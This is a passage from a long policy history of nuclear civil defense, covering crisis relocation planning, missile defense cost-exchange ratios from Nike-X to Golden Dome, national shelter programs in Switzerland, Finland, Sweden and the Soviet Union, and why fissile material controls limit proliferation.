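Evacuation helps in both columns because a dispersed population takes more weapons to kill, whereas an attacker can overcome a fixed shelter with a larger bomb or a different height of burst. The assumptions about warning and movement were harder to defend, since the United States had no working plans for evacuating its large cities. The reviewers calculated that an attack on the Soviet Union halfway through an evacuation would kill 30 million more people than one after everybody had left.

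### The arms control agency's dissent

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency disagreed with almost everything in the review. It had insisted on the 60 percent lower bound for Program 3, which Huntington thought was too low. He prepared replies to four objections he expected from the agency.

The agency held that any protection would be minor compared with the destruction of a nuclear war. Huntington answered that everyone was guessing about the destruction, that modest protection was better than none, and that the other agencies agreed it could save tens of millions of lives. He also wrote that the survivors, not the agency, should decide whether they envied the dead.

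It also criticized the review for neglecting what would happen after the first 30 days. Huntington replied that the review did mention later effects, but that any description of them would be "90 percent conjecture." This is his weakest answer, because uncertainty about the second month is no reason to treat everyone alive at the end of the first as saved. The review expected the war to damage 70 to 90 percent of the targeted industry with or without civil defense, and it conceded that the link between initial survival and recovery was unexplored. A large surviving population might rebuild the country or exhaust the food and medical supplies.

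The agency objected that the review assumed everything in the Soviet program would go as planned. Huntington accepted this objection for some measures but pointed out that the estimates for protecting the population covered several warning times.

The last objection was that Americans needed no plan because in a crisis they would drive to the hills, as they did on the Fourth of July weekend. Huntington replied, persuasively, that the estimates already assumed 10 percent of city dwellers would leave on their own, and that leaving does little good unless someone at their destination can house them, shield them from fallout and feed them for up to 30 days. But the 10 percent figure was a guess, and if more people left on their own and found shelter, Program 3 would add fewer survivors.

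Carter signed a directive in September 1978 that adopted much of Huntington's reasoning. It called for relocation planning and described civil defense as part of the strategic balance, meant to strengthen deterrence and make Soviet coercion in a crisis less likely. It set no deadline and did not commit the government to a specific program. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reportedly wanted to start an enlarged program in fiscal 1980, but that year's appropriation was the lowest ever, adjusted for inflation.

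### Reagan's request and the cities that refused

A directive President Reagan signed in early 1982 called for complete plans and working systems by the end of 1989. FEMA proposed a seven-year program costing $4.2 billion. That figure excluded blast shelters for about four million key workers, which would have cost another $3.6 to $6 billion.

Critics attacked the plan as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. The Center for Defense Information wrote that it would "make nuclear troops out of the citizenry." The House Appropriations Committee favored a greater civil defense effort but did not believe that crisis relocation would work. FEMA asked for $252.3 million for fiscal 1983 and received $147.9 million. The next year it asked for $253.5 million and received $169 million.

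In April 1984 GAO reported on how much of the relocation planning was complete. It did not evaluate FEMA's claim that relocation could raise initial survival from about 40 percent to as much as 80 percent. By the end of fiscal 1983, state planners had finished 1,489 of the 3,135 initial plans, which dealt mainly with moving people and receiving them. Nobody had finished any of the more detailed plans for keeping police, food and other services going afterward. The 30 most populous risk areas had 84 million people in all, and only 5 of those areas had even an initial plan. FEMA had put areas around strategic bases first, and the states tended to begin with smaller, easier places. GAO wanted the large cities to come first because relocation could save the most lives there.

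By June 1982, 39 communities, including New York, Houston, San Francisco and Seattle, had rejected key parts of the program, mostly relocation planning. That was a small number nationally, and most local governments did help state planners gather information. But few of those with finished plans were doing much to make them usable, and local officials were more interested in preparing for floods and industrial accidents. Virginia had assigned some of its counties to receive evacuees from Maryland and Washington, D.C., with almost no coordination among the three governments. In two of the four regions the auditors visited, planners were writing plans despite opposition from the local governments that would have to carry them out.

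Willingness to evacuate varied with where people lived. *Some Ecological Contexts of Attitudes Concerning Issues of Civil Defense* (Nehnevajsa, 1983) drew on interviews with 1,620 Americans in late 1978. People in poorer counties were more willing than those in richer ones to leave if the president recommended it and to go where officials told them. Residents of high-risk areas found relocation slightly more desirable than other people did. Respondents stated these intentions in peacetime, and no large American city ever tested them with a full evacuation.

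For fiscal 1984, FEMA presented relocation as part of a system for every kind of emergency, from tornadoes to nuclear attack. Two House subcommittee chairmen replied that FEMA had changed the words and names but not the substance. The Appropriations Committee repeated its doubt that the relocation plan would work.

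## Missile defense and the cost of overwhelming it

Missile defense is meant to destroy warheads before they explode, so it could save cities as well as the people in them. In the 1960s American engineers expected interceptors to work against a small, simple attack. But the Soviet Union could respond to a defense by adding missiles, often for less than the defense had cost. Partly for that reason, the United States signed a treaty in 1972 that left almost all its cities undefended. It withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and in 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome.

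### How interception works

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (December 1966) describes Nike-X, the missile defense system the Army then wanted to build. A long-range radar would detect an incoming missile so that computers could work out its path. An interceptor called Spartan would then fly out as far as 400 nautical miles and set off a nuclear warhead above the atmosphere. X-rays from the explosion could destroy an unprotected incoming warhead up to 100 miles away, or a hardened one within 5 to 10 miles. About a dozen Spartan batteries could give some protection to the whole country. A second interceptor, Sprint, would attack whatever got past Spartan. It could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, but its range was only 25 miles, so each city needed its own battery.

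Decoys are a problem because space has no air to slow them, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender must tell the two apart or shoot at both. Sprint's designers relied on the atmosphere to separate them, since air slows light objects more than heavy ones, but this left only seconds for the interception. McNamara expected both decoys and the methods of detecting them to keep improving, as had happened with bombers.

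An attacker can also saturate a defense by sending more objects than its radars can track or its interceptors can hit. The Army's previous system, Nike-Zeus, was especially vulnerable to this because its radars had to turn mechanically and it needed three interceptors for each incoming missile. Nike-X's radars steered their beams electronically and could follow many more objects. But nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, including those of the defender's own interceptors, could still blind them. The attacker could also set off bombs on the ground outside a defended city and let the fallout drift in, which is why planners wanted fallout shelters alongside interceptors.

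By the end of 1966 Sprint had flown six times, with one complete success, two partial successes and three failures. The Pentagon planned about 100 more tests for the whole system, but none could reproduce a large attack with sophisticated decoys. McNamara pointed out that if the government had built Nike-Zeus when the Army proposed it in 1959, for $13 to $14 billion, most of it would have needed replacing almost before it was ready.

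### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to cancel one dollar of the attacker's spending. At a ratio of 3, every dollar the attacker adds costs the defender three. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a study by Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer working for the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, used the ratio to compare measures that would protect the American population in the 1970s. People now apply the same idea to cyber and biological defense.

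Kent priced an interceptor at $1.25 million and a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million. He assumed that a missile aimed at a defended city would carry ten decoys or similar objects along with its warhead. By this initial calculation, firing one interceptor at each of the eleven objects would cost about $14 million, well below the price of the missile.

The defender, however, has to place its interceptors before it knows which cities the attacker will choose, and the attacker can do the most damage by hitting undefended places first. Each defended city also needed a $400 million radar installation. Keeping 62 percent of Americans alive would have cost the United States about $80 million for each missile the Soviets added. Keeping 75 percent alive would have cost $260 million per added missile, about ten times what the missile cost.

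A cheaper approach was to combine these defenses with American missiles aimed at Soviet missile sites. Its effectiveness depended on whether the Soviet Union put one missile at each site or three, which a single American warhead might destroy together.

| Americans surviving | Cost-exchange ratio, defenses alone | With strikes on sites holding three missiles | With strikes on sites holding one missile | Total US spending per Soviet dollar, one missile per site |
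|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | not given | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 62% | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 69% | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 10.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The first three columns of ratios show how much the United States must spend to offset each additional dollar the Soviet Union spends. The last column compares total U.S. spending on limiting damage with total Soviet spending on the attack.

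In the bottom row, each site has one missile. The Soviet Union spends $15 billion on 750 missiles, at $20 million each before allowing for failures. To keep 75 percent of its 210 million people alive, the United States has to spend 4.3 times as much, or about $65 billion, of which the first $5.8 billion goes to fallout shelters. If the Soviet Union then buys another 50 missiles for $1 billion, the United States has to spend another $3 billion to maintain the same survival rate.

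Settling for 54 percent would cost $13.5 billion. The other $51 billion saves about 44 million people, or roughly $1,200 per life if the war happens. A defense can therefore be worth buying even when the ratio is above 1. The American economy was about twice the size of the Soviet one, and a government might reasonably spend three dollars to cancel one dollar of enemy weapons that would otherwise kill thousands of its citizens. The ratio does show which side can more easily afford to keep going if both keep adding weapons.

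The best ratios in the table also depend on destroying Soviet missiles before launch. That could happen if the United States struck first, or if the Soviet Union attacked military bases and held back the missiles meant for cities. In an all-out surprise attack on cities, the United States would have only its interceptors and shelters, and the much worse ratios in the first column would apply.

A larger study that September, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), made the fairly optimistic estimate that about 70 to 75 percent of Americans would survive a Soviet retaliatory strike if the Soviet Union spent as much on attack as the United States spent on limiting damage. But it also showed that the United States could overcome a Soviet defense for less than the defense would cost. Every thousand pounds of American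 missile payload could carry five small warheads, and the Soviet Union would need $10 million to shoot them down, at $2 million per warhead. Putting that payload on new submarine missiles would cost the United States about $7 million.

### McNamara's forecast of the Soviet reply

By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building a missile defense around Moscow, Congress had voted money to prepare Nike-X for production, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start building it. McNamara advised Johnson against using Nike-X to protect cities from a Soviet attack. American policy relied on assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing its first strike. He believed that the Soviet Union wanted the same ability and would pay to keep it.

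He compared two versions of Nike-X. One defended the whole country lightly and added Sprints around 25 cities for $9.9 billion, which was essentially what the Joint Chiefs had recommended. The other put many more Sprints around 50 cities and cost $19.4 billion. He forecast that the Soviet Union would respond to the first with 200 new mobile missiles and to the second with 650.

| American deaths in 1976 (millions) | Soviet Union strikes first, no Soviet reply to the defense | Soviet Union strikes first, with reply | United States strikes first, no Soviet reply to the defense | United States strikes first, with reply |
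|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missile defense | 100 | – | 80 | – |
| 25 cities defended | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| 50 cities defended | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

The 25-city system would thus save 85 million people if the Soviet Union did nothing and 10 million if it responded. McNamara concluded that a defense would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense," but his own figures don't quite support that. If war happened, the 50-city system would save 25 million lives even after the Soviet response, at an investment cost of about $800 each. He expected a system aimed at the Soviet Union to end up costing about $40 billion over ten years, partly because cities such as Tampa and Sacramento would demand the same protection as New York, but that would still be only about $1,600 per life.

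The cost-exchange ratio in the memorandum depends on how many Americans the Soviet Union thought it had to be able to kill to deter the United States. If the number was 22 million, the United States would have to spend four dollars to offset each Soviet dollar. At 44 million it would have to spend one dollar, and at 66 million only 60 cents. McNamara's argument therefore relied less on the ratio than on his "virtual certainty" that the Soviet Union would respond whatever it cost.

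McNamara was much more favorable to a defense against China, which had just tested a nuclear missile with a range of 400 miles. A light system costing about $4 billion, plus $200 million a year to run, might prevent all American deaths from an attack by 25 Chinese missiles. Against 75 missiles, it might hold deaths below two million, compared with ten million with no defense. China would have few missiles and probably poor ones, and he thought the United States could keep ahead of its force beyond 1985 with modest additions. The same system could protect some American missile silos, which is easier than protecting a city because only some of the silos need to survive.

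### Why a defense might make war more likely

A defense is most effective against an enemy that has already lost many of its weapons. This gives a country with a good defense a reason to strike first and use its interceptors against the weakened retaliation. McNamara estimated that the Soviet reply to an American first strike would kill 80 million Americans if the United States had no defense, but 5 million if it defended 50 cities and the Soviets did not build up their forces. Soviet planners would have to allow for such an attack even if American leaders would never consider it. In a crisis, the Soviets might launch early to avoid losing their missiles, and that possibility would give American planners a reason to strike first.

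In calmer times the same fear would lead each side to build more missiles. McNamara could cite his own government's behavior as evidence. To get past a possible Soviet defense, the United States had spent $1.2 billion over five or six years on decoys and other penetration aids, and it was developing missiles with several separately aimed warheads.

The Joint Chiefs disagreed. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, told Congress in early 1967 that nobody could be sure how the Soviet Union would respond. He argued that a defense might save many lives, and that if only the Soviet Union had one, its leaders might come to think they could survive a war. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, made a simpler objection that year, saying that weapons for protecting people did not drive the arms race.

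Later events weakened the idea that American defenses were the main cause of Soviet buildups. In his memorandum, McNamara predicted that the Soviet Union would have 800 to 1,100 land-based intercontinental missiles by mid-1971. By 1972 it had about 1,500, although no American city had a missile defense. He could still have been right that the Soviet Union would respond to a defense by building more missiles, but it was evidently prepared to build them for other reasons too.

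### The ABM Treaty

McNamara had also asked Johnson to seek talks with the Soviet Union on limiting missile defenses. In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a light system to defend against Chinese missiles. Many residents of the cities it would protect did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, and in 1969 President Nixon renamed the program Safeguard and redirected it mainly toward defending missile silos. Soviet leaders had become more interested in limits, and formal talks began in November 1969.

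The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building missile defenses that covered their whole territory. Each side could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and the other around a field of missile silos. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air or in space. An amendment in 1974 cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational.

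The treaty achieved its immediate aim, since neither country built a national missile defense while it was in force. It did less to slow the growth of offensive forces. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides added thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

### Reagan's initiative and Nitze's test

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." He objected to a policy that kept Americans safe only by threatening to kill millions of other people. The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, looked for ways to attack missiles from space in the first few minutes after launch. An interceptor that destroys a missile while its engine is still burning also destroys all the warheads and decoys on board. This would remove one of the attacker's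 main advantages, though the Soviet Union could respond by building faster-burning engines or attacking the defensive satellites.

Paul Nitze, who had worked on both the Gaither report and the ABM Treaty, was Reagan's arms control adviser. In a speech in February 1985, he set two conditions for deploying a missile defense system. It had to be able to survive a direct attack, because otherwise it would invite one. It also had to be "cost effective at the margin," meaning that more defense had to cost less than the offense needed to overcome it. In Kent's terms, the ratio for the next dollar had to be below 1, so that an opponent would gain nothing by building more missiles.

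This was a demanding test because the Soviet Union could make the defense fail it just by spreading its missiles out. By Kent's figures, the defense would pass with three Soviet missiles at each site, where the ratio was 0.9. The Strategic Defense Initiative never produced a working system to which anyone could apply the test. It spent about $30 billion in ten years and deployed nothing before the Clinton administration redirected the work toward shorter-range missiles in 1993.

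### From treaty withdrawal to Golden Dome

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect the following June. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. McNamara had made a similar case for a light defense against China. The United States later installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to defend against North Korea.

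Russia's response partly supports both sides of the old argument. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but no threat to Russian security, and Russia signed treaties in 2002 and 2010 to reduce its deployed warheads. But in 2018 he presented a maneuvering glide vehicle and other new weapons as a response to American missile defenses.

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 had a much larger aim. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, called it a "fundamental shift" because it explicitly set out to counter the strategic nuclear forces of Russia and China. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, later raised the figure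 to $185 billion.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026) estimates that a system that does roughly what the order asks would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in space accounting for 60 percent. Without them, the cost would fall to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026). *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of $3.6 trillion from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group.

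Space interceptors are expensive because satellites keep moving, and most of them are over the wrong part of the world during the few minutes that a missile's engine burns. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that CBO's constellation of 7,800 satellites could engage only ten missiles at once. Payload, a space industry publication, puts its acquisition cost at $723 billion, since the satellites would need replacing every five years.

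That is about $72 billion for each missile the constellation could engage at one time. If the constellation has to grow in proportion to the attack, defending against an eleventh missile launched with the first ten would cost the United States roughly another $72 billion. At an assumed price of $200 million for the missile, the cost-exchange ratio would be about 360. This ratio covers only the space layer, and interceptors on the ground would add further chances to hit a warhead. But the space layer alone fails Nitze's cost test by a wide margin, and by Wilkins's count Russia and China may have about 750 intercontinental missiles between them.

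Guetlein rejects the estimate, arguing that CBO multiplied the cost of older technology that his design does not use. He told Breaking Defense (2026) that the challenge was "economics and scalability" rather than physics. CBO had to invent a design because the Pentagon had not released its own. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that CBO received its first briefing from Guetlein's office only five days before a Senate hearing on September 29. A cheaper design is possible, but costs would have to fall more than three hundredfold for the space layer to break even in the example above. Guetlein has told Congress that he will not put the space-based interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

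Doubts about the price cross party lines. TribLive reported that Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator who supports the plan, expects it to cost several trillion dollars if the government builds what Trump has described. At the September hearing, Angus King, an independent, concluded that protecting the whole country was "not in the cards" and asked who would be left out, the same question McNamara had expected from Tampa and Sacramento.

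So far the Golden Dome program has mostly tested how its parts work together. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first two large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Novelly's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026) reports Lockheed's statement in August that its new ground-based interceptor, which motor problems had delayed by 18 months, had passed two key tests. Further large tests depend on funding for fiscal 2027, and most of the program's money has come from special budget bills that the Republican majority can pass on its own.

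China may be working on similar weapons. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) describes a reported test in October 2026 in which a Chinese satellite fired at a missile launched from Earth. Nobody outside China seems to know whether it hit the missile, and a company that tracks satellites found too little evidence to confirm the test. Such a weapon could also attack other satellites, including American interceptors in orbit, which would make it harder to meet Nitze's condition that a defense survive an attack on itself.

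## Countries that built and kept shelters

Switzerland passed its shelter law in October 1963, a few weeks after the US House passed the shelter bill that Senator Jackson later shelved. The Swiss law required a shelter in every new dwelling, and Switzerland now has shelter places for its whole population of about nine million. Finland and Sweden also put shelters under ordinary buildings and have shelter room for most of their people. The Soviet Union ran a military program that sheltered leaders and key workers and planned to evacuate most other city residents.

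### Switzerland's legal duty

The current Swiss law, *Protection de la population et protection civile*, entitles every resident to a shelter place near home. Anyone who builds a house in a municipality that is short of places must build and equip a shelter, or pay a fee if the authorities don't require one. Hospitals and nursing homes must have their own shelters unless that is technically impossible. Officials cannot issue a building permit until they have decided what the owner must build or pay. Owners also pay for upkeep, and if they neglect it, the authorities can order the work at the owners' expense.

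The fee used to be CHF 400 to 800 per place. It rose to CHF 1,400 in January 2026 to match the current extra cost of building a shelter, according to *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025), a fact sheet from BABS, the federal civil protection office. At that price, nine million places would cost about CHF 12.6 billion, an expense Switzerland has spread over six decades and many building projects. Leo Hoegh's 1958 estimate of $125 per American comes to about $1,400 in today's money. The Swiss therefore pay about as much per place as Hoegh expected, or somewhat more, and get protection from blast as well as fallout.

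A typical private shelter is a basement room for five to fifty people, with reinforced concrete walls, an armored door and an emergency exit. A fan draws in air through a filter and keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so that unfiltered air cannot leak in. The shelter should withstand a blast pressure of about one bar, which a one-megaton bomb exploding in the air produces roughly 3 kilometers away. Ordinary houses collapse out to about 7 kilometers. Between those distances, the shelters could therefore save many people where an American fallout shelter might have been buried under the building above it.

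Cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, must inspect each shelter at least every ten years. Fans and filters have a life of forty years. If an inspector finds one older than that, the owner has five years to replace it. A fan that turns forty just after an inspection can therefore stay in place until it is about 55. BABS's *Shelters for the population* notes that the law has required bunk beds and dry toilets since 1987, but that some older shelters still lack them.

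In peacetime, Swiss owners can use their shelters as they like if they don't alter the walls, doors or ventilation and can have the shelter ready within five days. Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* mentions shelters used for wine cellars, party rooms and one pottery kiln. It also reports large regional differences, with places for 107 percent of residents in the canton of Bern but only 76 percent in Geneva. In 2010 Switzerland considered ending the requirement to build shelters, and in 2012 it exempted new buildings in areas that already had enough places.

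### Finland and Sweden

| | Switzerland | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters | 370,000 | 50,500 | 64,000 |
| Places | over 9 million | 4.8 million | 7 million |
| Places per 100 residents | over 100 | about 86 | about 66 |
| Average places per shelter | about 25 | about 95 | about 110 |
| Time allowed to prepare a shelter | 5 days | 72 hours | 48 hours |

Finland has required shelters under apartment blocks and offices since the 1950s. Owners must now build and pay for a shelter when a new building, or a group of buildings on one site, has at least 1,200 square meters of floor space, or 1,500 for industrial buildings and warehouses. The equipment must be inspected at least every ten years. In Helsinki, swimming pools and sports halls occupy some of the large rock shelters.

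Because the duty to build shelters applies only to large buildings, rural areas have few of them. The Finnish Government's draft bill on rescue services, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi pelastuslain, ajoneuvolain 30 §:n ja autoverolain 14 §:n* (2026), says that Helsinki has 34 percent more shelter places than residents, while South Ostrobothnia has places for about 48 percent of its residents. People without a shelter would have to improvise one or leave, mostly on their own.

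Accounts of the condition of Finland's shelters differ. Reuters (2023) reported a government inventory that found 91 percent able to withstand conventional attack and 83 percent equipped for gas or nuclear emergencies. In a 2024 debate in Finland's parliament, one member cited estimates that half of all shelters were unfit for use. The inventory is better evidence than estimates with no named source, but it found that owners often did not know they had to arrange inspections and that the quality of inspections varied widely. Finland sets no legal qualifications for inspectors.

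Sweden never aimed to shelter everyone. Planners chose locations by analyzing threats, according to *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, a guide from the Swedish civil defense agency MCF. The Local's *EXPLAINED* (2022) reports that construction stopped in 2002, so many newer districts have no shelters. It also quotes an inspector who found that owners had not expected anyone to check their shelters and that builders had drilled through the walls for pipes and cables, which can ruin the protection.

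### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union ran civil defense through its armed forces. A general who was also a deputy defense minister headed the organization, which had about 117,000 full-time workers. The White House review that Huntington summarized in 1978 describes a program meant to protect civilian leaders, shelter part of the essential workforce and evacuate the cities. In a sample of industrial sites, hardened shelters had room for 12 to 24 percent of the workers. Soviet doctrine also called for strengthening factories and spreading them out, but this was happening slowly or not at all.

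*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduced by Atomic Archive, describes the Soviet evacuation plan. Each city resident was assigned to an area on a collective farm, and the farmers had lists of the people they were to take in. The recommended sites were at least 40 kilometers from the city, and evacuees would quickly build simple shelters there if none existed. Some civil defense training was compulsory for all citizens.

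The review estimated that duplicating the program in the United States would cost about $2 billion a year, compared with actual federal spending of $140 million. About three-quarters of the $2 billion would have gone to personnel, who were far more expensive at American wages than at Soviet ones. Soviet civil defense spending in 1976 was about 400 million rubles. The CIA's *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs* put civil defense at only one to two percent of total Soviet defense spending. The $2 billion estimate therefore reflects the program's size better than its burden on the Soviet government.

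The most alarmed American analysts thought the Soviet program could decide the outcome of a crisis. Chester, Cristy and Haaland (1975), in *Strategic Considerations in Planning a Counterevacuation*, argued that if the Soviet Union evacuated its cities successfully, a nuclear war would kill fewer of its people than the Second World War had. An American president whose cities were still full would be in a weak bargaining position. They expected the Soviet evacuation to take three days and a well-planned American one a day in most cities, because the United States had ten times the passenger transport. But they thought Americans would ignore orders to leave after one or two false alarms, whereas the Soviet government could order its population out repeatedly.

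The White House review attributed less of the Soviet advantage in survival to civil defense than the alarmed analysts did. It attributed the advantage mainly to the smaller total explosive power that American weapons would deliver. Even with a successful evacuation, it estimated that an exchange in 1978 would immediately kill 23 to 50 million Soviet citizens, about one to two times the usual estimate of 27 million Soviet deaths in the Second World War.

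The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had good reason to doubt the Soviet plans. Evacuating a city in winter, with few private cars, depended on trains, trucks and several days of warning. The Oak Ridge researchers had drawn many of their conclusions from written plans and from the obedience they expected of Soviet citizens. Evacuation could still have saved millions of people if the government had ordered it in time, but the plans were poor evidence that Soviet leaders could count on surviving a war.

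### How the programs lasted

In Switzerland and Finland, owners pay most of a shelter's cost once, as part of the price of a new building, so the legislature doesn't have to vote on the whole program every year the way Congress did. Swedish shelters depend more on the national budget. Sweden's new shelter law, *Lag om skyddsrum och skyddade utrymmen* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), provides compensation for building and upkeep.

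A building code adds shelters slowly, and only where developers choose to build. Finland adds about 800 shelters a year, and at that rate a country starting with none would need about sixty years to match Finland's current stock. The Soviet government could choose which factories and officials to protect first, but it had to pay for the shelters and staff itself.

Foreign policy also made shelters easier to justify in the three smaller countries. None of them had nuclear weapons or belonged to a military alliance during the Cold War, so shelters could not weaken a threat of retaliation or worry allies in the way John Foster Dulles feared. They might also have suffered fallout from a war between other countries. But neutrality was not essential, since the Soviet Union had the largest program of the four and Finland has kept its building requirement since joining NATO in 2023. Finland's long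 border with Russia may help explain why it kept building after Sweden stopped.

Switzerland staffs its civil defense partly through compulsory service. Men who do neither military nor civilian service must join, but Swissinfo reports that civil defense had only 57,000 members at the start of 2025, against a target of 72,000, and that membership could fall to 50,000 by 2030. Sweden is considering using conscripts to run its largest shelters and lead evacuations. Its civil defense agency, called MSB until 2026, concluded that this would require changing the law.

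Everyday use gives owners a reason to keep a shelter dry, lit and accessible. The Finnish interior ministry credits it for the fairly good condition of the country's shelters. The drilled walls in Sweden and the pottery kiln in Switzerland suggest that everyday use keeps shelters in good condition only if somebody also inspects them.

### What the war in Ukraine has shown

Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities with conventional missiles, drones and artillery, which place different demands on a shelter than fallout does. According to the Swiss civil protection office (OFPP) in its *Stratégie globale concernant les ouvrages de protection* (2025), Swiss shelters protect very well against near misses, flying fragments and collapsing buildings, but only partly against a direct hit by a heavy conventional weapon. The office bases that judgment on how the shelters are built, while the lessons it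 draws from Ukraine are mostly about how people behave.

Ukrainians have kept working and sending their children to school between attacks, so many are away from home when the alarm sounds. About 29 percent of Swiss residents commute to another municipality during the working week. The Swiss system also allows people up to 30 minutes to walk to a shelter, or 60 in the mountains. That can be quick enough for fallout from a distant explosion, but a missile may hit within minutes. The Swiss civil protection office now wants simpler protection for commuters in stations, garages and tunnels, without filters against radiation or gas.

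Shelters also have to be open. In June 2023 three people, including a nine-year-old girl, died in a missile attack outside a Kyiv clinic after they found its shelter locked. A Finnish study of the war, cited in the government's draft bill, found that Finnish shelters need backup power, communications, better access for disabled people and better equipment. The Swiss strategy notes that some Ukrainians have stayed in their homes even under constant attack, so evacuation plans cannot replace local protection.

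The evidence is stronger on what makes people use shelters than on how many lives shelters have saved. These lessons don't establish that number, because estimating it would require comparing similar attacks on people with and without shelter, and places with more shelters also tend to differ in warning time, air defense and the number of people who have already fled.

### The revival since 2022

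Sweden has adopted simpler protection most directly. Its new law took effect on June 1, 2026. According to the Riksdag's *More protective spaces to give stronger protection*, the law adds "protective spaces," which offer less protection than a full shelter. These can be metro stations, road tunnels or cellars. The government expects the changes to provide another 1.5 million places, according to the Swedish property magazine Fastighetstidningen.

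Repairing the existing shelters is slower. MCF's *Så går arbetet med upprustningen av landets skyddsrum* (2026) puts Swedish spending on modernization and inspection at SEK 140 million in 2025 and about SEK 200 million in 2026, or roughly SEK 3,000 per shelter. The agency planned to check 2,000 shelters in 2026. Checking every shelter at that pace would take 32 years, although inspectors had visited 41,000 in the previous eleven years. The agency is also modernizing 48 of the country's 166 largest shelters, some of which hold thousands of people.

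Switzerland has raised the fee and, since January 2026, has let cantons and municipalities that are short of shelter places require shelters in residential buildings with fewer than 38 rooms, which were previously exempt. The federal government plans to spend about CHF 220 million over 15 years on command posts and other civil defense facilities. Renovation of ordinary shelters is funded mainly by the fees owners have paid, and the cantons hold about CHF 880 million in such fees.

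Estonia has introduced a building requirement much like Finland's. Since July 2026, new housing, offices and many other buildings with at least 1,200 square meters of floor space have needed a shelter, according to the Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *From the beginning of July, shelters and places of refuge*. The threshold for industrial buildings and warehouses is 1,500 square meters. New shopping centers must include a public shelter at the owner's expense.

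Other countries are starting with fewer shelters. In January 2025, Norway's government proposed restoring a requirement, dropped in 1998, that large new buildings include shelters. A Polish law that took effect the same month commits at least 0.3 percent of national income a year to civil protection and civil defense. Germany had public shelter places for only about half a percent of its population in 2025. That year, the head of its civil protection office called for a million places in existing tunnels, metro stations, garages and basements, which would cover little more than 1 percent of the population.

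## Controls on fissile material and the spread of weapons to states

Sweden and Switzerland both looked into making nuclear weapons while they were building shelters, then gave up the idea and joined the Nonproliferation Treaty. Many other countries that could have built a bomb made the same choice. In March 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Controls on fissile material made a bomb slower to build and harder to hide. But American alliances and pressure also kept countries from trying, and researchers disagree about how much the treaty itself contributed.

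### Why fissile material is the chokepoint

Producing the uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of building a bomb. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, spent more than 80 percent of its roughly $2 billion on plants for making fissile material and about 4 percent on the Los Alamos laboratory, according to Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998). Design knowledge was never as scarce as fissile material. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to classified information to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design within about three years.

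The two main kinds of uranium atoms differ in weight by only about 1 percent, so enrichment takes many precisely made centrifuges working in sequence. Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, takes thick shielding and remote-controlled equipment because the fuel is intensely radioactive. Few companies make the specialized parts. Uranium and plutonium can also be weighed, they give off characteristic radiation, and the same kilogram cannot be in two places at once.

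Strict control interferes fairly little with civilian industry, since most power reactors run on uranium enriched far below bomb grade. Highly enriched uranium fuels some research reactors and naval vessels, and a few countries mix plutonium into reactor fuel.

The weak point is that a centrifuge plant making reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Most of the work lies in the early stages, when the plant has to remove the largest amount of uranium-238:

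| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Work done toward 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | 0% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 20 | 67% |
| 20% | 5 | 89% |
| 60% | 1.7 | 97% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 1.1 | 100% |

The last column assumes that the plant discards uranium with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in it. Fueling one large power reactor for a year takes about as much enrichment work as making the uranium for 20 bombs. A government with a plant that can fuel one such reactor could therefore produce bomb material quickly, so outsiders want to know how the government is using it.

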